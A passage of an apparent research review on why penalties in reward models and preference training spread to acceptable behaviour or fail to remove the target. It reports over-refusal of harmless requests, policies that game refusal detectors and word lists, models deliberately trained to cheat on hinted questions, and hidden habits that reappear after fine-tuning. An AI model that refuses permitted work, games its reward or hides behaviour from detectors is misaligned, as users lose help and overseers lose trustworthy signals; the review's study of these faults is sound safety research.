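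Across the 32 models, those that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones (rank correlation 0.89). The last version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for instance, refused few harmless requests but only 62% of harmful ones. This correlation alone doesn't show that penalties spread, because it would also appear if all the models were equally good at telling the two kinds of request apart and differed only in how cautious they were.

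Comparing models that are equally strict with harmful requests is more informative. On XSTest, GPT-4 and Llama 2 without its system prompt both fully refused 97.5% of the unsafe questions, but Llama 2 fully refused more than twice as many of the safe ones. Extra caution can't explain that difference, so Llama 2 was worse at telling safe questions from unsafe ones.

Changing one model and retesting it gives better evidence about causes. Cui and colleagues cite work by Bianchi and colleagues (2023), who found that adding safety examples to fine-tuning made models safer but could also make them refuse safe requests that resembled unsafe ones. Instructions can have a similar effect, though its size varies a lot between models. When Cui and colleagues told models to be both helpful and safe, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused around 35% more harmful requests and 55% more harmless ones. For Mistral Large, the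 increases were around 20% and 10%. All these results describe the behaviour of policies, and a policy can refuse too much even if the reward model behind it gives needless refusals low scores.

### Text by and about minority groups

Attempts to make language models less toxic offer a clearer before-and-after comparison. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2, an early language model, in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. One method fine-tuned the model on non-toxic comments, and the others used a toxicity classifier or a second language model to steer or filter its output.

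The researchers measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text, on three sets of tweets: non-toxic tweets in African American Language (AAL), versions of the same tweets in White Mainstream English, and tweets with identity words such as "gay" or "Muslim". One of the steering methods multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the mainstream tweets and by 4.3 on the tweets with identity words.

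Stronger steering did more damage to the model's handling of AAL. The original GPT-2 had about three times as much perplexity on AAL as on the mainstream versions, and the strongest setting of another method raised that ratio to almost 400. Crowdworkers who compared the detoxified models' continuations of tweets with those of the original GPT-2 also found a greater loss of quality for AAL.

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labels. Annotators who don't know AAL often mistake it for toxic language, and many toxic comments attack minorities, so the names of these groups become associated with the toxic label. A detector trained on such data produces more false alarms on acceptable text by or about those groups. The change of medium may also contribute, since the methods were trained on website comments and tested on tweets. That change could reduce accuracy most on the kinds of tweets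 the model already predicted worst.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues found similar effects when they removed toxic documents before training. They filtered the training data of a 1.4-billion-parameter model with Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. The strictest filter kept only 22% of the documents. Without filtering, the model predicted sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering raised the loss more for the sentences about women than for those about men, more for AAL tweets than for mainstream ones, and more for text about marginalised ethnic groups than for text about European Americans.

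One explanation is false alarms on these texts. Another is that AAL made up only 0.07% of the original documents, and any large cut might hurt a rare dialect most. Training a model on a random 22% of the documents would help distinguish these explanations.

When models had been strongly detoxified, human raters judged that most of the outputs the classifier scored above 0.75 for toxicity were not toxic. Of the outputs from the most strictly filtered model that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

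When a penalty relies on a detector, a larger share of the detector's flags are false as the target behaviour becomes rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of toxic replies and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable ones. When half of all replies are toxic, about 5% of its flags are false. Once training has reduced toxic replies to 1%, about 85% of its flags are false, even though the detector hasn't changed. The penalty then falls mostly on acceptable replies that the detector misclassifies as toxic.

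Average loss can also hide serious damage. Welbl and colleagues prove a limit for filters that act on finished text. If every text has at least a probability ε of passing the filter, filtering can't raise the loss per token of a text with n tokens by more than

−(ln ε) / n

A filter that passes only 1% of texts about female actors could make them up to 100 times rarer relative to other texts, but the loss per token on a 100-token text would rise by at most 0.046. A large gap in loss between groups is therefore evidence of bias, but a filter can be heavily biased and still produce only a small gap.

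### Reward models and African American Language

Neither detoxification study tested a reward model. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17, including some that derive their scores from DPO-trained policies. They translated the prompts and replies in 1,843 non-programming preference pairs from RewardBench into AAL, using grammar and spelling rules that AAL speakers had checked. After translation, the reward models' agreement with the original preference labels fell by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17.

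One reward model preferred a refusal when a prompt in mainstream English asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, but it preferred a reply that supplied a PIN when the prompt was in African American Language ("What my partner iPhone PIN?").

A uniform penalty on AAL would lower the scores of both replies in a translated pair equally and leave their ranking unchanged, so it can't explain the loss of accuracy. The reward models were worse at telling good replies from bad ones in AAL, which is a different fault from giving the dialect lower scores.

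To test for a penalty on AAL, Mire and colleagues compared each reply's scores before and after translation. All 17 models scored the mainstream versions higher, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03 (an effect size of 1 means the average difference equals one standard deviation). The preference remained when the prompt was in AAL, so a policy trained on these scores would learn to answer AAL speakers in mainstream English. Users wouldn't necessarily dislike this, since Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

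The penalty for AAL is less certain in text that people wrote themselves. On 2,365 pairs of human-written AAL texts and mainstream equivalents, six reward models significantly preferred the mainstream version, nine preferred AAL, and two showed no clear preference. These texts were mostly tweets without prompts, unlike the data reward models normally score. But the reward models may have marked down the translated replies for odd writing as well as dialect, since AAL speakers had rated text from one of the translation tools at only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness.

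Mire and colleagues also don't show that a penalty caused either fault. They suggest that reward models are trained on too little AAL, which could make them less accurate even if no labeller rejected a reply for its dialect. Their findings are direct evidence of a problem in reward models, but they only indirectly support the idea that negative feedback spreads to acceptable behaviours.

### Replies that admit uncertainty

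Honest doubt resembles evasion because both use phrases such as "I'm not sure", so penalising evasive replies could teach a reward model to favour false confidence. Mire and colleagues list a bias against expressions of uncertainty among the known faults of reward models, citing *Relying on the Unreliable* by Zhou and colleagues (2024).

Such a bias could have a simpler cause than a spreading penalty. If labellers pick the more confident of two answers, the reward model learns that preference directly. Penalties still carry a risk, however. When IR3 corrected an over-cautious policy, it also removed the reward for hedging, and the refusal counts don't measure whether the policy still expressed uncertainty when it had reason to.

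Testing for this takes four versions of the same answer: correct or wrong, and confident or hedged. Suppose a reward model gives them these invented scores:

| | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | −0.3 |

Hedging lowers the score by 0.8 points whether or not the answer is correct, so the policy always gains by sounding sure, even when it is guessing. If the hedged wrong answer scored 1.3 instead, hedging would add 0.8 points to a wrong answer and take 0.8 from a correct one. It would then raise the expected score whenever the policy had less than a 50% chance of being right. A developer who compares only the average scores of confident and hedged answers can't tell whether the reward model discourages needless hedging or all hedging.

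### How to audit a reward model for spread

One way to look for spread is to estimate how many points each feature of a reply earns, before and after training on the negative feedback. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, did this with a linear regression:

reward of reply = α + β₁ × feature₁ + β₂ × feature₂ + … + error

Each feature is 1 if the reply has it and 0 if it doesn't. Its coefficient β estimates how many points the feature adds when the other features stay the same. Each prompt has its own baseline α, which removes anything that affects both replies to that prompt equally.

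One study used regression to relate reward model scores to 19 features of the replies in a public dataset of 160,800 preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the replies for these features, and the scores came from two related reward models, one trained with the dataset and one without it. The coefficient for harmlessness was −0.85 in the model trained without the dataset and 2.09 in the model trained with it, while the coefficient for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. A developer could use the same comparison to test a penalty on flattery. If the coefficient for flattery falls and the coefficient for warmth barely changes, the penalty has probably not spread to warmth.

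The method can easily miss spread because it drops some closely related features. Features that usually occur together are hard to separate, so Revel and colleagues drop any feature whose variance inflation factor exceeds 5. The factor is 1 / (1 − R²), where R² is the share of a feature's variation that the other features predict. With only two features, the limit corresponds to a correlation of about 0.89. An audit of flattery might therefore drop warmth because the two are closely related, even though spread is most likely between such features.

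A single coefficient also averages over situations. Training on the dataset increased the reward for refusing, but that doesn't show whether needless refusals gained as much as justified ones. The regression needs an extra term:

reward of reply = α + β₁ × refusal + β₂ × (refusal × harmless request) + other features + error

Refusing a harmful request now earns β₁ points, which should be positive, and refusing a harmless one earns β₁ + β₂, which should be negative.

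Individual pairs can show damage that isn't visible in the coefficients. Training on the dataset raised the reward model's agreement with human choices from 57% to 74% of pairs, with 26% of pairs changing from wrong to right and 8% from right to wrong. Those 8% are a good place to look for spread, though some of the human labels may be wrong. Among pairs where GPT-4 Turbo's labels favoured one reply, they matched the human choice for only 47% of the pairs that changed from right to wrong, compared with 86% of those the reward model ranked correctly both before and after training.

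Changing a feature of a reply and scoring it again tests that feature more directly than regression, which relies on the replies already in the data. Revel and colleagues had a language model alter the tone of a random 1% of the dataset and used a text-similarity model to check that the meaning stayed close to the original. Agreement with human choices fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features they examined, only positivity had a significant effect. The odds of a new error rose by 13% when the preferred reply became less positive, and by 12% when the rejected reply became more positive.

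To test whether a penalty on flattery also reduces the reward for warmth, developers would need two sets of edited replies, one with flattery removed but warmth kept, and one with only warmth removed. If removing warmth lowers a reply's score by less after the penalty than before, the reward for warmth has fallen. Language models can make mistakes in both editing and labelling, so people should check a sample of each. Revel and colleagues found that some feature labels changed when a different model assigned them.

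### Labelling both sides of the boundary

The main remedy is to label acceptable lookalikes as well as bad behaviour. Suppose a linear reward model scores a refusal relative to an ordinary answer using two features of the request, the word "kill" and a harmful aim. Training on one preference pair that favours refusing to explain how to kill a person, with a step size of 1, raises both weights from 0 to 0.5. Refusing that request now scores 1.0 higher than answering it. Refusing a request about killing a Python process also scores 0.5 higher than answering it, because the request contains "kill" even though it has no harmful aim.

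Adding a pair in which the labeller prefers a helpful answer about the Python process changes only the weight on "kill", which falls to −0.12. Refusing still scores 0.38 higher than helping on the harmful request, but it scores 0.12 lower on the harmless one. A second pass over both pairs widens these margins to 0.62 and 0.29. The second label initially reduces the lead for refusing the harmful request, but it trains the model to rely on the request's aim rather than the word "kill".

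Röttger and colleagues suggest this kind of contrastive training because it has helped with lexical overfitting elsewhere, but they did not test it on refusals. OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) applies the same principle to the training reward by scoring needless refusals as well as unsafe answers.

A reward that penalises only unsafe answers makes refusing everything an optimal strategy, so it should penalise needless refusals too. Suppose an unsafe answer loses 10 points, a needless refusal loses 1, and the policy estimates that a request is harmful with probability p. Answering then loses 10p points on average and refusing loses 1 − p, so the policy should refuse when p is above 1/11, or about 9%. If the penalty for a needless refusal is 5 points, the threshold rises to a third. The developer still has to decide how bad each error is.

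Labelling both the unwanted behaviour and its acceptable lookalikes helps only if the labels are correct. If annotators mistake African American Language for toxic language, adding more of their labels will reinforce the mistake. Developers also have to know which lookalikes to include. Harmless questions containing the word "kill" train a reward model to handle that word, but not to treat dialects fairly.

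Cui and colleagues call refusal "a false binary" because a model can often help with part of a request without providing anything harmful. For example, a shop owner who asks about common shoplifting methods needs to know what to watch for. Labels that record only whether the model refused would not distinguish a useful answer about prevention from a detailed guide for thieves.

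## Does a penalty remove the behaviour or only the form it was trained on?

A penalty can also suppress too little of the behaviour. Suppose developers penalise the reply about the dazzling talk until the chatbot stops writing replies like it. The chatbot might then please users in another way, for example by agreeing with their mistaken opinions. It might still flatter users in situations that training didn't cover, such as when commenting on a business plan. Or the flattery might disappear everywhere, then come back when a customer fine-tunes the chatbot on other data. A test that repeats the training prompts would miss all of this. Developers also have to read what the chatbot writes in place of the penalised behaviour, try unfamiliar prompts, and test again after further training.

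### Four rewards for forgetting the same facts

Unlearning experiments show substitution clearly because people can usually check whether an answer reveals a fact, whereas they may disagree about whether a compliment is flattery. Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, trained chat models to stop revealing facts about ten famous people, including Bruce Lee and Karl Marx. They wanted the models to answer rather than refuse. For example, a model asked about the martial art Bruce Lee created should say something useful about martial arts in general and nothing specific to him.

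They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters using GRPO with four rewards. The simplest gives an answer 1 if it contains none of the words and phrases on a list about the person, and 0 otherwise. The second also discourages refusals. An answer with a listed word still gets 0, but any other answer gets 0.4 plus 0.6 times a detector's estimated probability that it isn't a refusal. The third, a rubric reward, gives refusals 0 and passes the remaining answers to a language model, which checks whether they reveal facts about the person, stay on the broader topic and contain useful information. The fourth, included for contrast, rewards the model for refusing.

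The table shows what four answers to the question about Bruce Lee would earn if the detector and the judge made no mistakes.

| Answer | Word list | Word list, refusals discouraged | Rubric | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the martial art, using a listed word | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Describes it without a listed word | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains martial arts in general | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

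The word list gives the same reward to a paraphrase, a refusal and a good general answer, so GRPO mostly reinforces whichever one the policy already writes most often. Discouraging refusals still leaves the paraphrase and the general answer with equal rewards. Only the rubric distinguishes the answer the researchers wanted from the other two.

After training, each model answered 60 new questions about the person it was meant to forget, and a separate language model labelled the answers. The table gives medians across the ten people for the smallest and largest models. One answer can have several labels.

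| Reward | Model | Useful on the broader topic | Reveals facts about the person | Refuses or avoids the topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 0.5B | 5.8% | 2.5% | 98.3% |
| Word list | 7B | 95.8% | 50.0% | 18.3% |
| Refusals discouraged | 0.5B | 90.8% | 57.5% | 20.0% |
| Refusals discouraged | 7B | 97.5% | 36.7% | 45.8% |
| Rubric | 0.5B | 98.3% | 0.8% | 70.8% |
| Rubric | 7B | 98.3% | 1.7% | 77.5% |
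| Refusal | 0.5B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Refusal | 7B | 9.2% | 6.7% | 95.0% |

Before any training, nearly every answer revealed facts about the person. With the word list, the smallest model stopped revealing them by refusing or avoiding almost every question. The largest model kept answering, but half of its answers still revealed facts. Balbastre and colleagues point out that aliases, paraphrases and related ideas can get past a word list. The rubric kept leaks at or below about 3% at every model size. The rubric's high figures in the last column are less worrying than they look, because that label also covers changing the subject, as a general answer about martial arts does.

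The rubric's success depended on how the policy behaved before training with it. All the models in the table had first gone through a short round of supervised fine-tuning on general answers of the kind the rubric rewards. Without this warm-up, the smallest model learned from the rubric for only five of the ten people, and the largest for none. Even a well-written reward can reinforce only what the policy sometimes writes, and larger models seemed to reveal facts in almost every answer they sampled, so rewards within a group differed too little for GRPO to use. The warm-up wasn't enough by itself, since the largest model still revealed facts in 97.5% of its answers afterwards.

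These figures come from one training run per combination of person, model and reward. They also cover only each model's most likely answer. A model that leaves a fact out of that answer may still state it when it samples more randomly, as chatbots normally do.

### Answers that satisfy the detector

Some of the policies learned to score well with answers that the refusal detector misclassified. Under the reward that discouraged refusals, a 1.5-billion-parameter model responded to a question about Karl Marx with an apology and several paragraphs about its programming and ethical standards. The detector did not classify this as a refusal, although the model had not answered the question. Under the reward for refusing, a 7-billion-parameter model responded to a question about Marlon Brando's acting with "This method is transformative," which the detector counted as a refusal.

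The rubric also had gaps. It gave full marks to a general answer about martial arts that contained doubtful details and stopped mid-sentence. Similarly, Dynalize's policy found new exploits after the researchers retrained its reward model on the old ones. More generally, penalising whatever a detector reports can train a policy to hide a behaviour rather than stop producing it.

### Faster forgetting with the same blind spot

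A word-list penalty can carry more information than a simple pass or fail. Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, compared three versions on the same benchmark, using a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 20 unlearning targets. The binary version is the word list described above. The exponential version counts the listed words in an answer, m, and gives a reward of

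e^(−m/τ)

where τ sets how quickly the reward falls. At the best value they found, 0.5, a single listed word cuts the reward from 1 to about 0.14, and two cut it to about 0.02. The weighted version subtracts more for words closely related to the person. If the model has to forget Stephen King, mentioning *The Shining* costs more than mentioning a minor detail.

The weighted reward produced as much forgetting in 500 training steps as the binary reward did in 1,500. Its final lead was modest. The score on fill-in-the-blank questions about the targets fell from 0.657 before training to 0.346 with the weighted reward and 0.372 with the binary one. The exponential reward finished slightly behind the binary one on all three tests of forgetting, although the abstract describes both new rewards as consistently better.

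All three versions give a reward of 1 to an answer with no listed words. Finer penalties bring the policy to that point sooner, but a paraphrase that avoids the listed words still gets the full reward. The benchmark could also fail to detect this, because it measures forgetting by how much of the reference answer's wording the model reproduces, and refusals and paraphrases both lower that overlap. In Balbastre and colleagues' tests with 3-billion-parameter models, all four rewards improved the forgetting score, even though some of the resulting models gave useful general answers and others refused nearly everything.

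Word penalties can miss paraphrases and also affect knowledge they weren't meant to remove. In the experiment by Zaradoukas and colleagues, fill-in-the-blank scores on neighbouring facts, which the model was supposed to keep, fell from 0.604 to between 0.458 and 0.474 under the three rewards.

### Behaviours that appear only later

Developers usually penalise behaviour they have seen. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave models a bad habit that ordinary tests would not reveal. They trained two open models on ordinary web text mixed with 1,000 invented documents about a character with two unrelated habits. One character, Ducky, explains science in the style of a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. After training, the models showed almost no sign of either habit.

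The researchers then fine-tuned the models to explain science like a rubber duck, using examples that did not target friendship. The models began urging users to let their friendships drift away. Across three characters and two models, the untrained habit appeared in 23% to 93% of answers to questions designed to bring it out. Models given the same fine-tuning but not the documents never showed it. Hahm and colleagues call this link a behavioural coupling.

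The link was fairly specific. Another character was interested in quantum mechanics because it wanted to conquer humanity. Fine-tuning the model on an interest in quantum mechanics made it express a wish for conquest far more often than fine-tuning it on an interest in chemistry, after which it did so in 10% of answers. Links could also form chains. When the researchers added documents about a character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky, a model fine-tuned only on the rubber-duck style recommended whisky in 64% of answers. No document described both the rubber-duck style and the whisky, so a search for one that did would have found nothing.

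A prompt could have a similar effect to fine-tuning. When a system prompt told the model to adopt the first habit, the second appeared in 45% to 56% of answers on average, depending on the character. A developer who tested the model without such a prompt would have found nothing to penalise. Reinforcement learning would not have helped either, because penalising the policy's own answers has no effect on a behaviour that never appears in them.

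Developers can get around that by writing the examples themselves. Hahm and colleagues wrote 1,000 answers that displayed the hidden habit and used Negative Preference Optimization to make such answers less likely. When they then fine-tuned the model on the other habit, it learned that habit, and the hidden one appeared in 0% of answers. This worked for all three characters, but only because the researchers knew which habit to suppress. They describe the result as a proof of principle. They tested the model after further fine-tuning, so the result doesn't establish whether a system prompt could still have brought out the hidden habit.

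The documents presented each pair of habits as an established fact about a character, which probably made the links stronger than most in ordinary training data. But such links also occur without invented characters. Hahm and colleagues cite a finding by Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) that training language models to be warmer can make them more sycophantic. A developer who has suppressed flattery and later fine-tunes the chatbot for warmth should therefore test for flattery again.

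### Which suppression survives more training

Even when developers know which behaviour to suppress, later training may bring it back. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies this in models deliberately trained to misbehave. One kind cheats on multiple-choice questions if the prompt contains a hint pointing to a wrong option, such as a claim that a senior researcher has chosen E. Without a hint, it answers normally. The other kind learned to write insecure code and, as a side effect, gives harmful answers to many unrelated questions.

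For the cheating models, the researchers could write training data that addressed the fault directly. They took 1,000 questions with hints and supplied sound reasoning and the correct answer for each. One method was supervised fine-tuning on these answers. Another was GRPO, with a reward of 1 for the correct option and −1 for the hinted one. They also tried gradient ascent on examples of cheating, and a method of their own called PEARL, which works as follows:

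1. The misbehaving model answers the training questions, and the researchers save its bad answers.
2. During training, they cut a saved answer at a random point and have the policy continue from there. The policy also writes ordinary answers from the beginning.
3. The reward covers only what the policy wrote itself, and the update changes only the probability of that part.

The policy therefore practises correcting itself after a bad start, an approach He and colleagues based on a finding by Qi and colleagues (2025) that standard safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. Because PEARL uses old rejected responses only as starting points, it should also avoid the likelihood displacement that DPO can cause by pushing against them.

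The next table shows how often GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with 20 billion parameters, switched from a correct answer to the wrong one suggested by a hint. The original model did this 26.1% of the time, and training it to cheat had raised the rate to 70.3%.

| Method | After suppression | After 2,000 more examples of cheating | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
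| GRPO | 6.6% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

The last two columns come from separate tests. Training on unrelated reasoning data roughly doubled the cheating rate for every method, though it stayed well below that of the original cheating model. Training on new examples of cheating raised the rate more. The researchers had used 2,000 examples to create the cheating model, but a similar number raised the suppressed models' cheating rate only about half as much or less. If the training settings were comparable, even ordinary supervised fine-tuning left the model with some lasting resistance to relearning the behaviour.

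PEARL was not always the most durable method. On Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, it was about as durable as supervised fine-tuning after 500 new examples of cheating and less durable after 2,000. He et al. suggest that supervised examples work well here because they address the exact cue that triggers the cheating.

Qwen3-4B also showed a clear case of substitution. Gradient ascent cut its cheating rate to 0.6%, the lowest of any method, but the model then answered only 0.7% of the questions with hints correctly. It had mostly replaced the hinted wrong option with other failures. The cheating rate alone would have made this look like a success because it counts only switches to the hinted option.

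The insecure-code model had no cue to target, so the researchers used 500 general safety examples instead. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, 100 times each, and had GPT-4o-mini judge the answers. The misbehaving model gave harmful answers 29.5% of the time.

| Method | Harmful answers after suppression | After 18,000 more insecure-code examples |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.8% | 14.8% |
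| GRPO after a supervised warm-up | 3.2% | 6.3% |
| PEARL after a supervised warm-up | 1.0% | under 2% |

PEARL's advantage here is mainly that its suppression holds up better under further training. Without the warm-up, GRPO reduced harmful answers to 0.25% and PEARL to 0.13%, so the difference immediately after suppression was small. After further training on insecure code, PEARL did clearly better than GRPO, even when GRPO had the same number of attempts per prompt. Training on unrelated reasoning data barely affected the rate of harmful answers.

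GPT-4o-mini also supplied the reward for GRPO and PEARL, so both policies could have learned to score well with that particular judge. To check this, He and colleagues ran additional tests with other judges. Their durability tests cover only training on more insecure code and more reasoning problems. A model that stays safe after both could still regain the behaviour through training on something else, as the results with invented characters showed.

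### What DPO changes inside a model

If a little training can bring a behaviour back, the model may have kept the underlying ability all along. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for that ability in GPT-2 medium, which has about 355 million parameters. Each of its layers contains 4,096 units, often called neurons. Each unit has a key vector, which determines when it becomes active, and a value vector, which it then adds to the model's internal state. Some value vectors make particular words more likely.

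The researchers trained a linear probe to recognise toxic text and used it to find the 128 value vectors that pointed most strongly towards toxicity. Several of these promoted swear words or insults. They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations, and its average toxicity score on difficult prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

Lee and colleagues found that the toxic value vectors were still there after DPO. Every set of weights they compared had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The toxic units activated less strongly because many tiny changes in earlier layers had shifted the internal state away from the regions that activate them. They concluded that DPO had bypassed the ability to write toxic text without removing it. When they multiplied the key vectors of just seven toxic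 units by ten, the toxicity score rose to 0.458, about its original level, while the model predicted ordinary text as well as before.

Later work, which Lee co-authored, revised part of this explanation. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 medium and three newer models. In each original model, they set only the activations of the most toxic units to their post-DPO values. If DPO worked mainly by reducing the activation of toxic units, this should have produced most of its effect, but changing 256 units produced 23.9% of the effect in GPT-2 medium, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, 3.1% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B.

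Most of the effect came from small changes spread across the network. Between 52% and 58% of all units moved away from the direction associated with toxicity and the rest moved towards it, so the reduction was the net effect of many opposing changes. Some units that pointed away from toxicity also became more active. Yang and colleagues sorted the units that helped reduce toxicity into four groups and set them all to their post-DPO activations. This lowered toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 medium and Mistral, and slightly less in Llama and Gemma.

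Given the correction, the earlier experiment with seven units shows that the old ability was still available, but not that DPO had worked by switching those units off. Amplifying a few toxic units tenfold can make a model toxic again even if most of DPO's effect came from changes elsewhere. The value vectors also stayed almost unchanged in the three newer models, which is consistent with DPO suppressing the ability without deleting it. A change spread over thousands of units would be harder for a developer to locate and check than a change to a few.

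Preference training may act partly on things that have little to do with the behaviour developers care about. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) separates the effect of preference training into interpretable features and measures how much each kind contributes to lowering the training loss. In a 9-billion-parameter model, style-related features contributed nearly six times as much as alignment-related ones. Rejecting flattering replies could likewise teach a policy to write more plainly without stopping it from telling users what they want to hear.

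### Learning a text from its penalty

GPT-2 could write toxic text before DPO, so the ability's survival is unsurprising. A penalty can also introduce material the model had never seen, because the model has to process a rejected example to learn from it. Roger (2023), in *LLMs Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, tested whether a model could later produce text it had seen only in penalised examples.

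Roger used made-up passwords, each a sequence of 16 tokens drawn from a set of 26, so that the model could not know them from earlier training. He first trained Pythia-160M, a small open model, to write random passwords. He then used DPO to make 2,560 specific passwords less likely after the word "regular", showing each one 60 times as the rejected response. The model had to memorise these passwords to avoid them.

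In the last phase, he trained the model to write 95% of the forbidden passwords after the word "reverse", while continuing the DPO training. He never rewarded the remaining 5% in any context. If the model had learned only to repeat the passwords he now rewarded, the others should have been no more likely than chance. At their peak, they were 13% more likely than chance on average. The result was consistent across eight runs (p < 0.0003).

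A 13% increase is tiny in practice, since there are more than 10²² possible passwords. The effect also depended on favourable conditions. Roger froze half of the network's layers during the DPO phase, and the effect appeared only in some Pythia models and only when the passwords he never rewarded made up less than a quarter of the forbidden ones. The last phase also gave the model a direct incentive to use what it had memorised from rejected examples, which ordinary preference training may never do.

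The practical risk arises when rejected examples contain secrets, such as a flaw in a company's software that a policy found and exploited during training. Penalising the exploit requires showing it to the model again. Roger recommends that developers either limit the sensitive information in such examples or demonstrate that this kind of leak is very unlikely in their own systems.

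## Can a reward model be corrected only where it is wrong?

Retraining a reward model to fix one score can change many others. Developers can instead leave the existing reward unchanged and add a correction that stays close to zero wherever the reward is already right. Researchers have tested two such corrections in simulated control tasks. Preference-Based Reward Repair learns the correction from comparisons between recorded behaviours, while suppression patching lowers the reward around individual flagged states. For language models, researchers have recently tried editing particular features inside the reward model.

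### Adding a learned correction to an existing reward

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start with a reward that somebody wrote by hand and that policies exploit. They keep this reward and add a correction g to it:

repaired reward = old reward + g

The correction is a neural network that outputs a number for each transition, meaning a state, the action chosen there and the state that follows. Adding up these numbers over a trajectory τ, with slightly less weight on later steps, gives its total correction, g(τ). The method improves g in rounds:

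1. A policy trains on the current repaired reward.
2. The developers record trajectories from this policy and from a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. A labeller compares them in pairs and picks the better one each time.
3. The network learns g afresh from all the comparisons so far.

If the policy has learned to exploit the reward, its trajectories will score highly but lose comparisons with those of the reference policy. The comparisons therefore concentrate on errors that the policy already exploits.

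Because the Bradley-Terry loss leaves open which of the two scores should move, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add two terms that settle it:

loss = preference loss + λ₁ × agreement term + λ₂ × disagreement term

- The preference loss is the Bradley-Terry loss, computed from each trajectory's total repaired reward.
- The agreement term covers pairs that the old reward ranked correctly. It is the average of g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)², so it keeps the corrections to both trajectories near zero.
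- The disagreement term covers pairs that the old reward ranked wrongly. It is the average of g(preferred)², so it discourages changes to the preferred trajectory but allows any reduction for the rejected one.

Suppose the old reward gives 5 points to a trajectory that exploits it and 2 points to a trajectory that people prefer. The table shows three corrections that put the preferred trajectory 1 point ahead.

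| Correction | Rejected trajectory | Preferred trajectory | Disagreement term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the preferred trajectory by 4 | 5 | 6 | 16 |
| Move each by 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Lower the rejected trajectory by 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

All three have the same preference loss, so the disagreement term decides between them and favours lowering the rejected trajectory.

The agreement term relies on the assumption that a correct ranking means correct scores, which can be false. A reply that is both flattering and warm may rightly rank above a rude one, and the agreement term would then preserve the points it earned for flattery. To let the data override the assumption, the researchers set both weights to 10 divided by the number of correctly ranked pairs, so the two terms shrink as such pairs accumulate. Both terms also restrict only a trajectory's total. If g adds 3 points at one step and removes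 3 at another, the total is about zero and neither term penalises the change.

### Four simulated tasks

The researchers tested the method on four tasks in which earlier work had found reward hacking.

| Task | Flaw in the old reward | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic restrictions | Ignores the political cost of lockdowns, so the policy keeps them strict when few people are infected | Imitates real governments' strategies |
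| Giving insulin to a patient with diabetes | Puts the cost of treatment before the patient's health | Imitates a few runs of a simple controller |
| Merging cars onto a highway | Rewards average speed, so autonomous cars block the on-ramp | Imitates a few runs of a model of human driving |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | Counts tomatoes as watered while the agent stands at a sprinkler | Waters only some of the tomatoes |

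A program with access to the true reward labelled the pairs instead of people, with random errors that followed the Bradley-Terry model. Each round used 361 comparisons in the traffic and tomato tasks, 1,521 in the insulin task and 6,241 in the pandemic task. The program could supply these instantly, but a person would need a long time to compare thousands of simulated epidemics.

The strongest comparison is with residual reward modelling, which Cao and colleagues introduced in 2025 for robotic manipulation. It also adds a learned correction to an existing reward, but it fits the correction with the ordinary preference loss and compares the current policy's trajectories with one another, choosing the pairs it is least certain about. Other baselines learned a reward from scratch, held the policy close to the reference policy, or combined these approaches.

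The main results average three random seeds. After two updates, Preference-Based Reward Repair beat every baseline in three of the four tasks and tied with learning from scratch in the traffic task. By the end, it matched or beat every baseline in all four. The researchers then ran six more seeds, with fewer rounds in every task except the tomato task. Over all nine seeds, the method had a statistically significant lead over each baseline in at least one round of every task except traffic. No baseline significantly beat it once the comparisons had begun.

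The tomato task shows how the alternatives fail:

- **Learning from scratch.** After 1,800 comparisons, the learned reward gave points for entering any tomato's square. The true reward pays only for the first visit, so the policy stayed on one tomato.
- **Residual reward modelling.** The policy always headed for the sprinkler. Trajectories that passed more tomatoes on the way won their comparisons, so the correction rewarded those tomatoes and the policy never explored the rest of the grid.
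- **Preference-Based Reward Repair with the ordinary loss.** The reference policy's trajectories usually won, so the correction raised the reward for the few tomatoes it watered. The trained policy then copied it.

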